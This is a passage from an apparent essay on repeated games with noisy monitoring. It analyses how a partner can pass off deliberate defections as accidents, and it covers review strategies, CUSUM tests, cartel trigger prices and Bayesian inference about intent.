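
The square-root protection works only if Ben uses the whole record. Suppose he uses a sliding window of the last 100 rounds and tolerates 11 defections in it, the most that three standard deviations allow. Ann can then defect deliberately about six times in every 100 rounds, because her old defections leave the window as she adds new ones. Over 10,000 rounds, that makes about 600 deliberate defections, compared with 65 if Ben used the whole record. With a sliding window, the share of rounds in which she can defect deliberately stays fixed instead of shrinking as the record grows. Tit-for-two-tats is an extreme case, with a window of two rounds and a tolerance of one defection.

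Wiping the record at regular intervals has much the same effect, and so does a change of identity. If Ann can leave and come back under a new name, she gets a new allowance each time, so she does better the more often she does it. A fresh start every 100 rounds gives her 6.5 deliberate defections per 100 rounds, while one every ten rounds gives her about 20 per 100.

Ben could be stricter with newcomers, but that would hurt honest ones. If he tolerated no defections in the first ten rounds, 40% of honest newcomers would break his rule by accident.

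Keeping every defection on record forever creates a different problem if the threshold is a fixed number rather than a rate. An honest Ann reaches her twelfth accident after 240 rounds on average, and a rule that tolerates 11 would then punish her. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies such a rule in a population whose members keep meeting new partners. Two people cooperate only if both their records are below a cutoff K. Cooperation can survive because people have limited lifetimes, so newcomers with clean records replace those whose records have reached K. The analysis takes the limit in which lives are long and noise is rare.

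Even then the rule cannot support cooperation in the donation game. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as fractions of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The cutoff rule can support cooperation in that limit only if g is no greater than l/(1 + l). In the donation game g and l are always equal, and with b = 3 and c = 1 both are 0.5, while l/(1 + l) is 0.33. Defecting on somebody with a bad record adds to one's own record too, so people must be willing to damage their records to avoid helping a defector, but not to exploit a cooperator. When defecting saves the same amount in both cases, a rule that counts only defections cannot give them both incentives.

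### A wrong accident rate

Everything so far assumes that Ben knows e. Suppose he believes it is 5% when it is really 4%. Ann can then add one deliberate defection per 100 rounds, on top of those the margin allows. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 100 extra defections, more than the three-standard-deviation margin itself allows.

If the true rate is 6%, Ben's mistake harms honest partners. At first the margin is wide enough to cover the error, but after about 4,300 rounds the margin shrinks below one percentage point, and from then on an honest Ann's average record is over the threshold. More data makes this worse, since Ben becomes ever more certain that her record doesn't fit a rate of 5%.

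To be safe, Ben would have to keep his margin at least as wide as his uncertainty about e. If he knows the rate only to within one point, the margin cannot shrink below one point, which makes it the kind of fixed margin that Rubinstein warned against. Ben cannot tell from Ann's record alone whether she is honest, because an honest partner with an accident rate of 6% and a dishonest one who adds one point to a rate of 5% produce the same count. He needs other information, such as the records of other partners or [evidence of intent beyond the count]. Other partners' records help only if those partners are honest, since a true rate of 5% would look like 7% if they all added two points.

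Ann may also be able to change the accident rate. If Ben expects 5% of her parcels to go missing, she can switch to a cheaper courier who loses 8%. If Ben keeps his benchmark at 5%, the extra losses count against her just as deliberate defections would, so she has a reason to take care. But if he updates the benchmark from her past losses, he will come to excuse her carelessness, and she can then switch to a courier who loses even more.

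Concealment has a similar effect. Rubinstein notes that his result still holds if society discovers only a fraction of acts, as long as it multiplies the accident rate by that fraction when it sets the threshold. At e = 5% and a discovery rate of 80%, the threshold should approach 4%. But society must also estimate that fraction correctly. If Ben thinks he sees every defection and Ann hides half of them, she can defect in 10% of rounds and he will see only 5%.

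### Radner's review strategies

Radner dealt with discounting by judging the record one review period at a time. In his model a principal, such as a business owner, hires an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. Each round ends in success or failure, and effort makes success more likely. The principal pays a constant wage for R rounds and then counts the successes. If the agent has reached a quota, a new review period starts with a clean record. If not, both sides spend a penalty phase of M rounds doing only what is best for themselves in the short run, and then the next review period begins.

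The quota is an honest agent's average number of successes, minus a margin of error B. Radner sets B proportional to the review length R raised to some power between ½ and 1, and makes the length of the penalty phase proportional to R. Because the power is above ½, B grows faster than the standard deviation of the number of successes, so an honest agent's chance of failing goes to zero as reviews get longer. The tolerated shortfall per round also goes to zero, because the power is below 1.

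Suppose, for example, that e = 5% and that B is 6.5 at R = 100 and grows with R to the power 0.6. The margin of error, B, is then 26 defections at R = 1,000 and 103 at R = 10,000. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, caps an honest agent's risk of failing at 11% for R = 100, 7% for R = 1,000 and 4% for R = 10,000. The true risks are much lower. Radner proved that with long enough reviews and patient enough players, both sides can get as close as they like to the payoffs of full cooperation.

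Reviews have their own weakness, which Radner describes. Suppose Ben reviews Ann every 100 rounds and passes her if he has seen at most 11 defections. If he has seen four after 93 rounds, she can defect in all seven remaining rounds and still pass. If he has seen 12 after 60 rounds, she has already failed, so she may as well defect in the remaining 40, and Ben would lose 120 points. An honest agent with bad luck therefore has no reason to stay honest until the next review.

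Radner suggested two repairs. The principal can share with the agent the proceeds of any successes beyond the quota, so that the agent still gains from working after meeting it. The penalty phase can also lengthen with the size of the shortfall, so that an agent who is bound to miss the quota still has a reason to keep the shortfall small. Radner thought these changes would help but did not know whether they would give the best possible result.

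Another remedy is to hide the running score, so that Ann cannot tell whether she is safe. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the benefit is limited. Pooling many rounds gives more accurate evidence but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects almost cancel out when players are patient. In games with finitely many moves, hiding the score reduces the loss by at most a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/(1 − δ). They also find that the best review length is of the order of 1/(1 − δ), which suggests around ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and around 100 at δ = 0.99. A ten-round review is too short for the square-root effect to give Ben much protection.

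### Running tests

Ben can avoid fixed periods by updating a score after every round and acting when it gets too high. A simple score may be enough, since Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, found that in Radner's game without discounting, a linear summary of the record and a single threshold achieve nearly everything that more complicated strategies can.

Checking after every round raises the risk of wrongly accusing an honest partner. In an endless game, an honest Ann is certain to cross a threshold of three standard deviations at some point, even though she is unlikely to cross it in any single check. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that controls this risk over the whole game. In its general model, players agree on how often each should choose each move, and punish permanently once the record is no longer consistent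 with the agreement.

To apply the test to Ann, Ben starts with a score of 1. After each defection, he multiplies the score by his current estimate of her defection rate divided by 5%. After each cooperative move, he multiplies it by his estimate of her cooperation rate divided by 95%. If she is honest, the score stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. (The score also rises if she defects too seldom, which Ben can ignore.) In exchange for this guarantee, Ben gives Ann more room to defect. By my calculation from the score, she has room for about 10 extra defections after 100 rounds, 31 after 1,000 and 99 after 10,000, roughly one and a half times what a threshold of three standard deviations allows.

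Capitaine and colleagues prove that this test deters only partners who deviate at a constant rate. A partner who changes her behaviour can exploit a good record, because a long honest past outweighs recent evidence. The three-standard-deviation threshold has the same flaw. After 10,000 honest rounds with the average number of accidents, Ann could defect 69 times in a row before she crossed it, and Ben would lose 207 points. If she instead doubled her defection rate to 10%, he would need about 1,400 more rounds to notice.

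Their alternative is to test each batch of rounds separately and ignore earlier batches. This works against deviations of any kind, but it has the same weaknesses as reviews. Ann can deviate slightly in every batch, and if she discounts the future, she can move her permitted defections to the start of the batch, where they are worth most to her. Each batch also carries a small risk of a false alarm, so honest players who continue long enough will eventually trigger the punishment, which is permanent.

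CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that discards credit for past good behaviour without dividing the game into periods. Ben adds 0.925 to a score for each defection he observes and subtracts 0.075 for each cooperative move. He never lets the score fall below zero, so Ann cannot save up credit by cooperating. He retaliates when the score exceeds 6. At an accident rate of 5%, the score tends to drift down, and an honest Ann sets off a false alarm roughly once every 8,000 rounds. Seven defections in a row always trigger the alarm, however good her earlier record. If she doubles her defection rate, she triggers it after about 200 rounds on average.

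CUSUM is weaker against slow, steady exploitation. If Ann can see the score, she can hold it just below 6 by defecting only when that won't push it over. Her observed defections then average 7.5% of rounds, which allows her about 250 deliberate defections per 10,000 rounds, compared with 65 under the three-standard-deviation threshold. Ben can limit both bursts and slow exploitation by combining CUSUM with a threshold on the whole record, but an honest Ann then faces false alarms from both.

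## Punishing when no one can be proved guilty

One objection is that rational partners would never be exploited. Ben knows what Ann stands to gain from a disguised defection, so he can choose a rule under which she gains nothing from it and therefore stays honest. This objection holds in the model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), but the rule that protects honest players there also harms them.

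### The trigger price

In Green and Porter's model, the players are firms in a cartel that agree to limit their output to keep the price above its competitive level. This harms customers, but it is cooperation among the firms, and a firm that secretly produces more than its share gains at the others' expense. The firms sell identical goods and cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a price may be low because a rival cheated or because demand fell.

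The firms agree on a trigger price and keep their output low as long as the market price stays at or above it. When the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to the output it would choose without an agreement. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then the firms go back to restricting output.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the profit from producing slightly more equals the added risk of a war multiplied by what the firm would lose in it. Green and Porter add that the most profitable agreement usually sets a price below the monopoly price. Firms that are allowed to produce more gain less by cheating, so fewer or shorter wars are enough to deter them.

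Ann and Ben can use the same scheme. Suppose they share a kitchen and each sees only whether it is dirty, which happens 5% of the time when both have cleaned (a guest may have made the mess) and 25% of the time when one of them has not. Whenever it is dirty, both defect for M rounds. If both are otherwise honest, each earns a discounted average per round of

2(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + eδ(1 − δ^M)),

where e is now the 5% chance of a bad signal when both cooperate. A defection gains Ann 1 and raises the chance of a war by 20 percentage points. At δ = 0.9, the length of the war has these effects:

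| Rounds of war | Payoff per round if both are honest | Expected loss from one defection | Net gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

Three rounds are too few to keep Ann honest and four are enough. Anything longer only costs them more.

### Why the war has to happen

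Under the threat of a four-round war, neither player defects, and both know it. If the kitchen is dirty, Ben can be sure that Ann cleaned, because not cleaning would have made her worse off. Green and Porter point out that the same is true in their cartel. No firm ever cheats, and each can work out that a low price reflects weak demand rather than cheating, but they still fight the price war.

Once the war has begun, no player can gain by staying out of it alone. If Ben cleaned while Ann was defecting, he would lose 1 point and get nothing in return. But if they agreed at the start of a four-round war to skip it and carry on as if nothing had happened, each would gain about 6 points.

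But if Ann expected Ben to agree to this, she would lose nothing by defecting. She would then defect, and Ben could no longer be sure that a dirty kitchen was noise. His belief that she is innocent is correct only as long as he punishes her anyway. Ann has complete plausible deniability, but it doesn't help her because the punishment doesn't depend on whether she is guilty.

This is also the least realistic part of the model, because the players must always carry out a punishment that they know nobody deserves and that both would rather skip.

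Economists had usually taken a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, or that its members were fighting off a newcomer. Some concluded that governments did not need to intervene, since the market was already breaking up the cartel. In Green and Porter's model, however, price wars hold the cartel together. Their example is an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. It would have about one price war a year, which would take up a fifth of its time. These numbers are close to what Porter estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s, although Green and Porter say that few industries fit their assumptions.

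### What honest players pay

How much honest players lose depends mainly on how many times more likely the bad signal is when someone defects. Let the bad signal have probability e when both players cooperate and Le when one defects, and let P be the payoff each player loses from a punishment.

A player who defects raises the expected punishment by (L − 1)eP, which must be at least c to deter her. Honest players set off the punishment by accident with probability e, so it costs each of them eP per round. If (L − 1)eP is at least c, then eP is at least c/(L − 1). The most that either player can earn from steady cooperation, when punishments fall on both, is therefore

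(b − c) − c/(L − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1.75 for L = 5 and 1 for L = 2. (The four-round war earned 1.73 because the ideal length at δ = 0.9 is about 3.6 rounds.)

The accident rate e has dropped out of the formula. If accidents become rarer and L stays the same, detection becomes rarer too, so each punishment has to be harsher, and the two effects cancel. Patience doesn't appear in it either. Players need a minimum of it, because the harshest punishment they have is to stop cooperating for good, which costs each of them δv/(1 − δ), where v is the payoff per round from the formula. This is harsh enough if

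δ ≥ c / (c + (L − 1)ev).

Beyond that point, more patience does not raise the payoff. The table shows both limits for e = 5%.

| L | Chance of a bad signal after a defection | Punishment needed, in points | Best payoff per round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 40 | 0 | none is enough |
| 2 | 10% | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 25% | 5 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.2 | 1.89 | 0.54 |

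Punishments cancel all the gains from cooperation when L = 1.5 and half of them when L = 2, even though neither player defects on purpose while they are cooperating.

### Signals that show who deviated

Much of this loss arises because the players can't tell from a dirty kitchen who, if anyone, defected, so the punishment has to fall on both. If each instead has their own shelf, which is dirty 5% of the time if its owner cleaned and 25% if not, Ann can pay Ben 5 points whenever her shelf is dirty, and he can pay her 5 whenever his is. Defecting raises her chance of paying by 20 percentage points, so she loses 1 point on average, which cancels her gain. An honest player pays 0.25 per round and receives 0.25, so both still earn 2. With L = 2 the fine would have to be 20, but honest players would still lose nothing on average. Refusing to pay is an open defection, and Ben can respond by ending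 the arrangement. That threat is enough to enforce a fine of 5 if δ is at least 0.71.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, distinguish between destroying value and shifting it from the "statistically guilty" to the "statistically virtuous". Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) gave the general condition, known as pairwise full rank, which requires Ann's deviations and Ben's to change the probabilities of the signals in different ways. If the signals satisfy it, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation, even without money. They can compensate each other with future favours, many of which cancel out because both players have accidents.

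A signal with only two values can't meet the condition. In a partnership model by Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), a joint project succeeds or fails with a probability that depends on the partners' total effort. The partners' best payoff is lower than the payoff from full cooperation, and the gap doesn't shrink as they become more patient. Radner's reviews and Rubinstein's record-based rule could avoid this loss because only one person had to be monitored for deliberate failures.

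*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes how this problem arose in the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to keep to a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing, but its defection was disguised because its partners could see that something had gone wrong and could not prove who had done it. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, which replaced a signal about the group with signals about each company. A company that had sold more than its share had to compensate those that had sold less by buying lysine from them.

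### Releasing information in batches

When signals cannot show who defected, players can still lose less to punishment by checking the signals less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect when players see each other's moves perfectly: a lower interest rate (meaning more patient players), shorter periods between moves, and a shorter delay before information arrives. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two changes hurt it when players are already patient.

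Delay helps because one punishment can then deter defections in several rounds. Suppose Ann and Ben learn the state of the kitchen only after every second round, and punish only if it was dirty both times. Honest players trigger the punishment with probability e². A defection in either round raises this to Le², so the ratio is still L. The expected punishment of an honest player is again c/(L − 1), but it now covers two rounds, so the expected punishment per round is half as large. With T rounds in a batch, it falls to c/(T(L − 1)). Ann doesn't gain by defecting in both rounds either, because that raises the probability of punishment to L²e², an increase more than twice as large as that from a single defection.

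At L = 5, batches of two raise the best payoff from 1.75 to 1.875, but they also make punishment so rare that it has to be much harsher. At e = 5%, honest players trigger it once in 400 batches, and each player must then lose about 100 points instead of 5. Ann and Ben therefore need a δ of about 0.98 instead of 0.74. Batches of three require a punishment of 2,000 points and a δ above 0.999.

The players must also learn nothing in the meantime because, as in Radner's reviews, a player who knows she is safe can defect freely. Here, she would know she is safe after seeing one clean round.

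### Defecting on purpose to sharpen the signals

Players can sometimes improve their information by occasionally defecting on purpose. In an example from Cavounidis and colleagues that uses Ann and Ben's payoffs, the bad signal appears 10% of the time if both cooperate, 20% if one defects and 90% if both do. With L = 2, the best payoff from steady cooperation is 1. But a defection by Ann is much easier to detect in a round when Ben defects too, because her defection then raises the chance of a bad signal from 20% to 90%.

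The best plan is for each player to defect at random in about 5% of rounds. This raises L from 2 to about 2.23 and cuts the loss from punishing from 1 to 0.81. The defections themselves reduce each player's payoff by 0.15, so each ends up with 1.04, a small improvement.

Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can gain far more if they also take their own past moves into account. In the simplest form of an example from their supplement, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −6. One public signal appears a third of the time when both players make the same move and never when exactly one defects, and a second signal appears otherwise. If the players punish after the second signal, L is only 1.5, and the formula gives 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, which is worse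 than never cooperating.

Kandori and Obara's players each defect with a small probability q and remember their own moves. A player who has just defected and then sees the first signal knows that the other defected too, because that signal never appears after a single defection. Both then stop cooperating. They ignore every other combination of move and signal, so a player who cooperated never triggers a punishment. At δ = 0.999, each defects in about 0.3% of rounds and earns 0.98 out of a possible 1.

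But people will defect at random only if both moves are worth exactly the same to them. The gain from defecting comes now and the loss comes later, so whether the two moves are equal depends on δ. At δ = 0.992, close to the lowest value at which the scheme works, q has to be about 4.1% and the payoff falls to 0.71. Suppose Ben tests Ann at that rate, but her δ is actually 0.999. She then strictly prefers to cooperate, so she never tests him by defecting, and he can defect as often as he likes without being caught.

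Cavounidis and colleagues studied this dependence in general. They call an equilibrium a Blackwell equilibrium if the players' strategies remain best responses to each other for every sufficiently high δ. When strategies depend only on noisy public signals and the players have no public lottery to coordinate on, such an equilibrium can almost never include the random defections that raised the payoff to 1.04. Punishments that follow a fixed plan are less sensitive to δ. The four-round war in the kitchen deters defection at any δ above about 0.87, so the players don't need to know the exact value.

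Private signals allow even less cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player's signal is independent of the other's once the moves are given, the only Blackwell equilibrium is to defect in every round. For example, the exact gap in cooperation that Kayaba and colleagues derived for two players using generous tit-for-tat changes with δ, so no single version of that strategy is a Blackwell equilibrium.

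### When players can adjust quickly

Reacting faster makes punishment more effective when players see each other's moves, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that it can make punishment less effective under noise. In their model, two firms sell identical goods and see a price that fluctuates continuously around a level set by their total output. As the time between their decisions shrinks to zero, their highest possible joint profit falls to what they would earn without any agreement.

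Shorter periods make each single defection less profitable, but they also leave less evidence of it. Suppose that overproducing for a whole day lowers the day's average price by one standard deviation of the noise, and that a war starts when the average since the last decision is two standard deviations below normal. With Ann and Ben's payoffs counted per day, the formula gives:

| Decisions per day | L | Payoff per day |
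|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.3 | below 0 |

The firms could raise L by reacting only to extremely low prices, which are stronger evidence of cheating. But such prices would be so rare that even a permanent war would not deter anyone. As the firms decide more often, they have to accept more false alarms per day to keep the deterrent, until the wars cost more than the agreement earns. If the time between decisions stays fixed, more patience helps in this model, because patient firms can wait for the extreme prices. Profits are highest when the firms decide at some intermediate frequency.

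Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why fast-moving firms can't imitate slow ones by judging the average price over a longer stretch. A firm that sees a high price early in the stretch knows that a price war is unlikely and produces more. If the early price is low, both firms cut back to avoid a war, so each bears only part of the cost of having overproduced. Knowing this, each overproduces from the start.

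Payments between the firms don't solve the problem either, because the price shows only total output. If firm 1 must pay firm 2 when the price is low, firm 2 has a reason to push the price down. The result also holds when the firms take turns producing. The lysine cartel avoided these conditions by measuring each member's output, and only once a month.

Whether cooperation survives also depends on the kind of noise. Abreu and colleagues studied signals that arrive as separate events. If defection makes a bad event, such as a customer complaint, more frequent, each complaint is equally strong evidence of defection however short the periods are, and some cooperation survives. If cooperation makes a good event more frequent, players can only punish its absence. In a very short period the good event is almost always absent, whatever the players did, so cooperation breaks down.

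### Whether to tune the rule

The objection is therefore right that Ben can prevent exploitation if L is high enough and both players are patient. Tit-for-two-tats and a fixed margin let Ann gain by defecting because they allow for accidents without accounting for what a defector would earn. Ben can instead base his rule on her incentives, but when the signals don't show who defected, that rule also punishes honest partners.

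Whether that is worth it depends on how many partners would otherwise cheat. If Ben never punishes, he earns 2 with an honest partner and −1 with one who always defects. With L = 5, a tuned rule earns him 1.75 with either, so it is better only if more than one partner in 12 would cheat. With L = 2, the threshold rises to one in three. Below the threshold, Ben does better by never punishing, even though some partners will exploit him.

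## Telling accident from intent

Whether Ben should punish Ann depends on how likely she is to cheat, which he can estimate from her record and revise as he watches her play. Ann has plausible deniability as long as his estimate stays below the level at which he would feel justified in punishing her.

### How suspicion grows

Suppose that 10% of partners are opportunists, who appear to Ben to defect in 15% of rounds, and that the other 90% are honest and appear to defect in 5%. Everyone has five accidental defections per 100 rounds, and an opportunist adds about ten deliberate ones. Among 1,000 partners, 15 of the 100 opportunists and 45 of the 900 honest partners appear to defect in any one round. If Ben sees Ann defect once, the chance that she is an opportunist is therefore 15 in 60, or 25%. An opportunist is three times as likely as an honest partner to appear to defect, but honest partners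 outnumber opportunists nine to one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, extends this to a whole record. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that Ann is an opportunist divided by the chance that she is honest. The odds start at 1/9. Each defection multiplies them by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. After k defections in n rounds, they are

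(1/9) × 3^k × 0.895^(n − k).

About ten cooperative moves cancel out one defection. Over 100 rounds, Ben's estimate depends on the number of defections as follows:

| Defections in 100 rounds | Chance that Ann is an opportunist |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 12 | 77% |
| 13 | 92% |
| 15 | 99% |

Ann can fairly easily blame ten defections on noise, but not 13. A threshold of three standard deviations allows 11, so punishment starts at 12, which is about right for this population. Nearly a quarter of partners with exactly 12 defections are honest, but only about 4% of those with 12 or more are, because most opportunists defect more than 12 times.

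The chance that Ann is an opportunist also depends on how common opportunists are. If they made up 1% of partners, 12 defections would imply a 23% chance that she was one. If they made up half, the chance would be 97%.

An opportunist can also stay hidden longer by defecting less. If Ben sees opportunists defect in 15% of rounds, he needs about 63 rounds on average for his suspicion to rise from 10% to 90%. If he sees them defect in 10% of rounds, he needs about 210, and at 6% he needs about 4,400, even if he knows exactly which rate to look for.

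Even if Ben were certain that Ann was an opportunist, he would gain nothing by simply ending the relationship. If Ben always cooperates and an accident means that Ann's help fails to arrive, an honest partner is worth 3 × 0.95 − 1, or 1.85, per round to him. An opportunist is worth 1.55, which is still better than having no partner. Ben gains by leaving if he can replace Ann, since a new partner is worth 1.82 on average and a partner with 12 defections only about 1.62. The threat of leaving also helps him if it keeps Ann honest.

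### Judging incidents together

Courts usually judge incidents one at a time. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) describes a defendant who faces two unrelated charges, each with an 80% chance of being true. A court that requires 90% certainty to convict must acquit on both, although the chance that the defendant committed at least one of the crimes is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The same court could convict another defendant on a single charge that is 91% likely to be true.

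Some legal scholars have proposed convicting a defendant whenever the chance that they committed at least one offence is high enough, even if nobody can say which one. In 2009, Harel and Porat named this the aggregate probabilities principle and argued that it would reduce errors and deter more crime. Pei and Strulovici note that firms routinely apply it when they dismiss an employee who faces several accusations, and that laws on organised crime have used it.

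One way Ben can make the courts' mistake is by judging each defection separately. Suppose he acts only if the chance that Ann is an opportunist reaches 50%, and he starts from 10% each time. Each defection raises his estimate only to 25%, so he would excuse a hundred defections in a row.

Keeping a record doesn't help Ben if he insists on proof that a particular defection was deliberate. A third of an opportunist's defections are accidents, so even if Ben knew that Ann was an opportunist, the chance that she meant any given defection would be only 67%. After 12 defections in 100 rounds, when he is still unsure whether she is one, the chance is about 51%. If he required 90% certainty, he could never conclude that a particular defection was deliberate, however many there were.

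Treating the incidents as independent, like the two criminal charges, leads to the opposite error. If Ben knows nothing else about Ann, the chance that she meant a given defection is two-thirds of 25%, or about 17%. If he assumes independence, he will calculate a 60% chance that at least one of five defections was deliberate. But an honest partner defects by accident five times in 100 rounds on average, and the true chance is about 0.1%. The incidents are not independent, because if Ann is honest, all of them were accidents. The calculation also ignores her 95 cooperative moves, so any honest partner would look guilty after enough rounds. Ben should instead use all the incidents and the cooperative moves to judge what kind of partner Ann is.

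Pei and Strulovici object to combining charges for a different reason. Earlier studies took the strength of each accusation as given, but how a court combines accusations affects who commits crimes and who reports them. Pei and Strulovici model a potential offender, such as a manager, who has two opportunities to commit a crime, each in front of a different witness. A witness who accuses the manager risks retaliation, which is worse if the court acquits.

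When the punishment is large relative to what the manager gains from a crime, the aggregate principle leads the court to convict only if both witnesses accuse the manager. The manager then commits at most one crime. A witness who saw it can infer that the other witness saw nothing and is less likely to accuse, which makes it risky to accuse alone. A witness who saw nothing risks less by making a false accusation, because the other witness may have seen a crime and may also accuse.

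Accusations become so uninformative that the court convicts innocent managers almost as often as guilty ones. The share of convictions that are wrongful then roughly equals the share of managers who are innocent. The court can therefore keep wrongful convictions to at most 20% of the total only if about 80% of managers commit a crime.

Judging the charges separately makes the chance of conviction proportional to the number of accusations. Some managers then commit both crimes, but the accusations are more informative. Pei and Strulovici find that separate judgment leads to fewer crimes overall if witnesses seldom make false accusations and the court tolerates a fairly high share of wrongful convictions. Otherwise, combining the charges is better.

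Ben avoids this problem if he combines only his own observations, but faces it again if he relies on reports from Ann's other partners, who may have their own reasons to complain or keep quiet.

### Stakes and timing

An opportunist prefers to defect when she has a lot to gain or her partner cannot respond, whereas accidents happen whether or not defecting would be profitable. Simply counting defections hides this difference because it treats tempting rounds the same as any others.

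Suppose that in ten rounds out of 100, b and c are five times their usual size, at 15 and 5. An opportunist who defects deliberately in three of these big rounds and nowhere else gains 15 points, and Ben loses 45. Three defections in ordinary rounds would gain the opportunist only 3. Including accidents, Ben sees about eight defections. About 13% of honest partners have at least that many, so the count alone raises his suspicion from 10% to only about 20%, even if he knows that opportunists behave this way.

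Now suppose Ben notices that four of the eight defections were in big rounds. An honest partner defects by accident in 5% of big rounds, so about one honest partner in 1,000 would do so in four or more of ten big rounds. Ben's suspicion rises to about 96%.

Timing can be just as revealing. A deliberate defection is safest just before the relationship ends, or while the partner's rule still allows another one. Suppose Ben tolerates 11 defections in every 100 rounds, and Ann defects 10 or 11 times in each of two consecutive blocks of 100. She has not broken his rule, but an honest partner would reach 10 or 11 by accident in only about 2.4% of blocks, and would do so twice in a row less than once in 1,000 times.

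Other patterns are weaker evidence. TRANQUILIZER, the program in Axelrod's tournament that never defected twice in a row, would have taken longer to detect, because when 12 accidents fall at random in 100 rounds, there is a 23% chance that no two are adjacent.

An opportunist can remove all these clues by choosing her rounds at random. But her three deliberate defections then gain her 4.2 points on average instead of 15, which is 72% less. She also sometimes has to defect when Ben can easily respond and cooperate when he can't.

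Some people give up money to make their choices look like chance. In an experiment by the economists Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), one participant, the dictator, divided a sum of money with another. Chance sometimes overrode the dictator's decision and gave the recipient a small amount that both knew in advance. Recipients saw what they got but not whether the dictator or chance had chosen it. The more often chance intervened, the more dictators gave exactly the small amount. When the experimenters set it at a dollar instead of nothing, many dictators gave exactly a dollar. They could have kept that dollar, but giving nothing would have shown that the choice was theirs. Recipients could not retaliate in a later round, so the dictators seem to have cared about how they looked.

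Evidence from stakes can mislead Ben if the rate of honest accidents also depends on the stakes. Cooking for ten people is harder than cooking for two, so an honest flatmate may fail more often on the evenings that matter most. If the accident rate in big rounds were 20% instead of 5%, about 12% of honest partners would have four or more accidents in ten big rounds. But people may also take more care when a lot is at stake, which would make an accident more suspicious. Ben therefore needs a separate accident rate for big rounds, and he has only a tenth as many rounds to estimate it from.

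### A program that tries to recognise noise

Whether a defection seems intentional also depends on what happened just before it. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, we can expect her to defect after Ben does, but not after both cooperated. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, used this idea in the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a program for the noisy prisoner's dilemma.

DBS predicts the partner's next move in each of four situations, defined by what each player did in the previous round. It starts by assuming the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the partner then makes the same move several times in a row in one situation (three times in Au and Nau's illustration), DBS treats this as a firm rule. Where it has no firm rule, it estimates the chance of cooperation from the partner's past moves, giving each round three-quarters of the weight of the round after it. It then chooses the move that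 would earn the most over the next 60 rounds if the partner kept behaving as predicted.

Suppose Ann has always cooperated after mutual cooperation and now defects. DBS records that she has broken this rule but keeps playing as if it still held. It counts further violations and resets the count to zero if she follows the rule the next time it applies. DBS treats her strategy as changed and begins to learn new rules only when the count exceeds a threshold, which was four in the most successful version.

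Waiting in this way protects DBS from clusters of accidents. When each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, a player in a 200-round game has an 84% chance of making two mistakes in a row at some point and a 16% chance of making three. Such a cluster can shift an average that gives most weight to recent rounds enough to look like a change of strategy. Au and Nau also entered a similar program that relied on the weighted average and could not detect noise. It came around 30th in three runs of the tournament and around 70th in the other two.

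Patience also helps when noise changes one of DBS's own moves. Players in this tournament did not know when this had happened, so a partner's justified retaliation could look unprovoked. DBS treats the retaliation as noise too and keeps cooperating, which usually prevents further retaliation.

The 2005 tournament had 165 programs, games of 200 rounds and a 10% chance that each move would flip. Seven of the nine versions of DBS finished in the top ten. The best version came third, averaging 408 points per game, while tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat came 30th and 33rd with about 388 each. The two programs ranked above DBS each had 19 helper programs that sacrificed their own scores to raise the main program's score.

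The following table shows how often each outcome occurred when DBS and the two simpler strategies played programs outside such teams. The last column is calculated by applying the tournament's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to these percentages.

| | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the program defects | Both defect | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS (best version) | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |
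| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |

DBS achieved almost as much mutual cooperation as tit-for-two-tats, but its partners took advantage of it less often. The comparison may favor DBS somewhat, because Au and Nau had written 20 of the 105 programs outside the teams, and most versions of DBS cooperated with each other.

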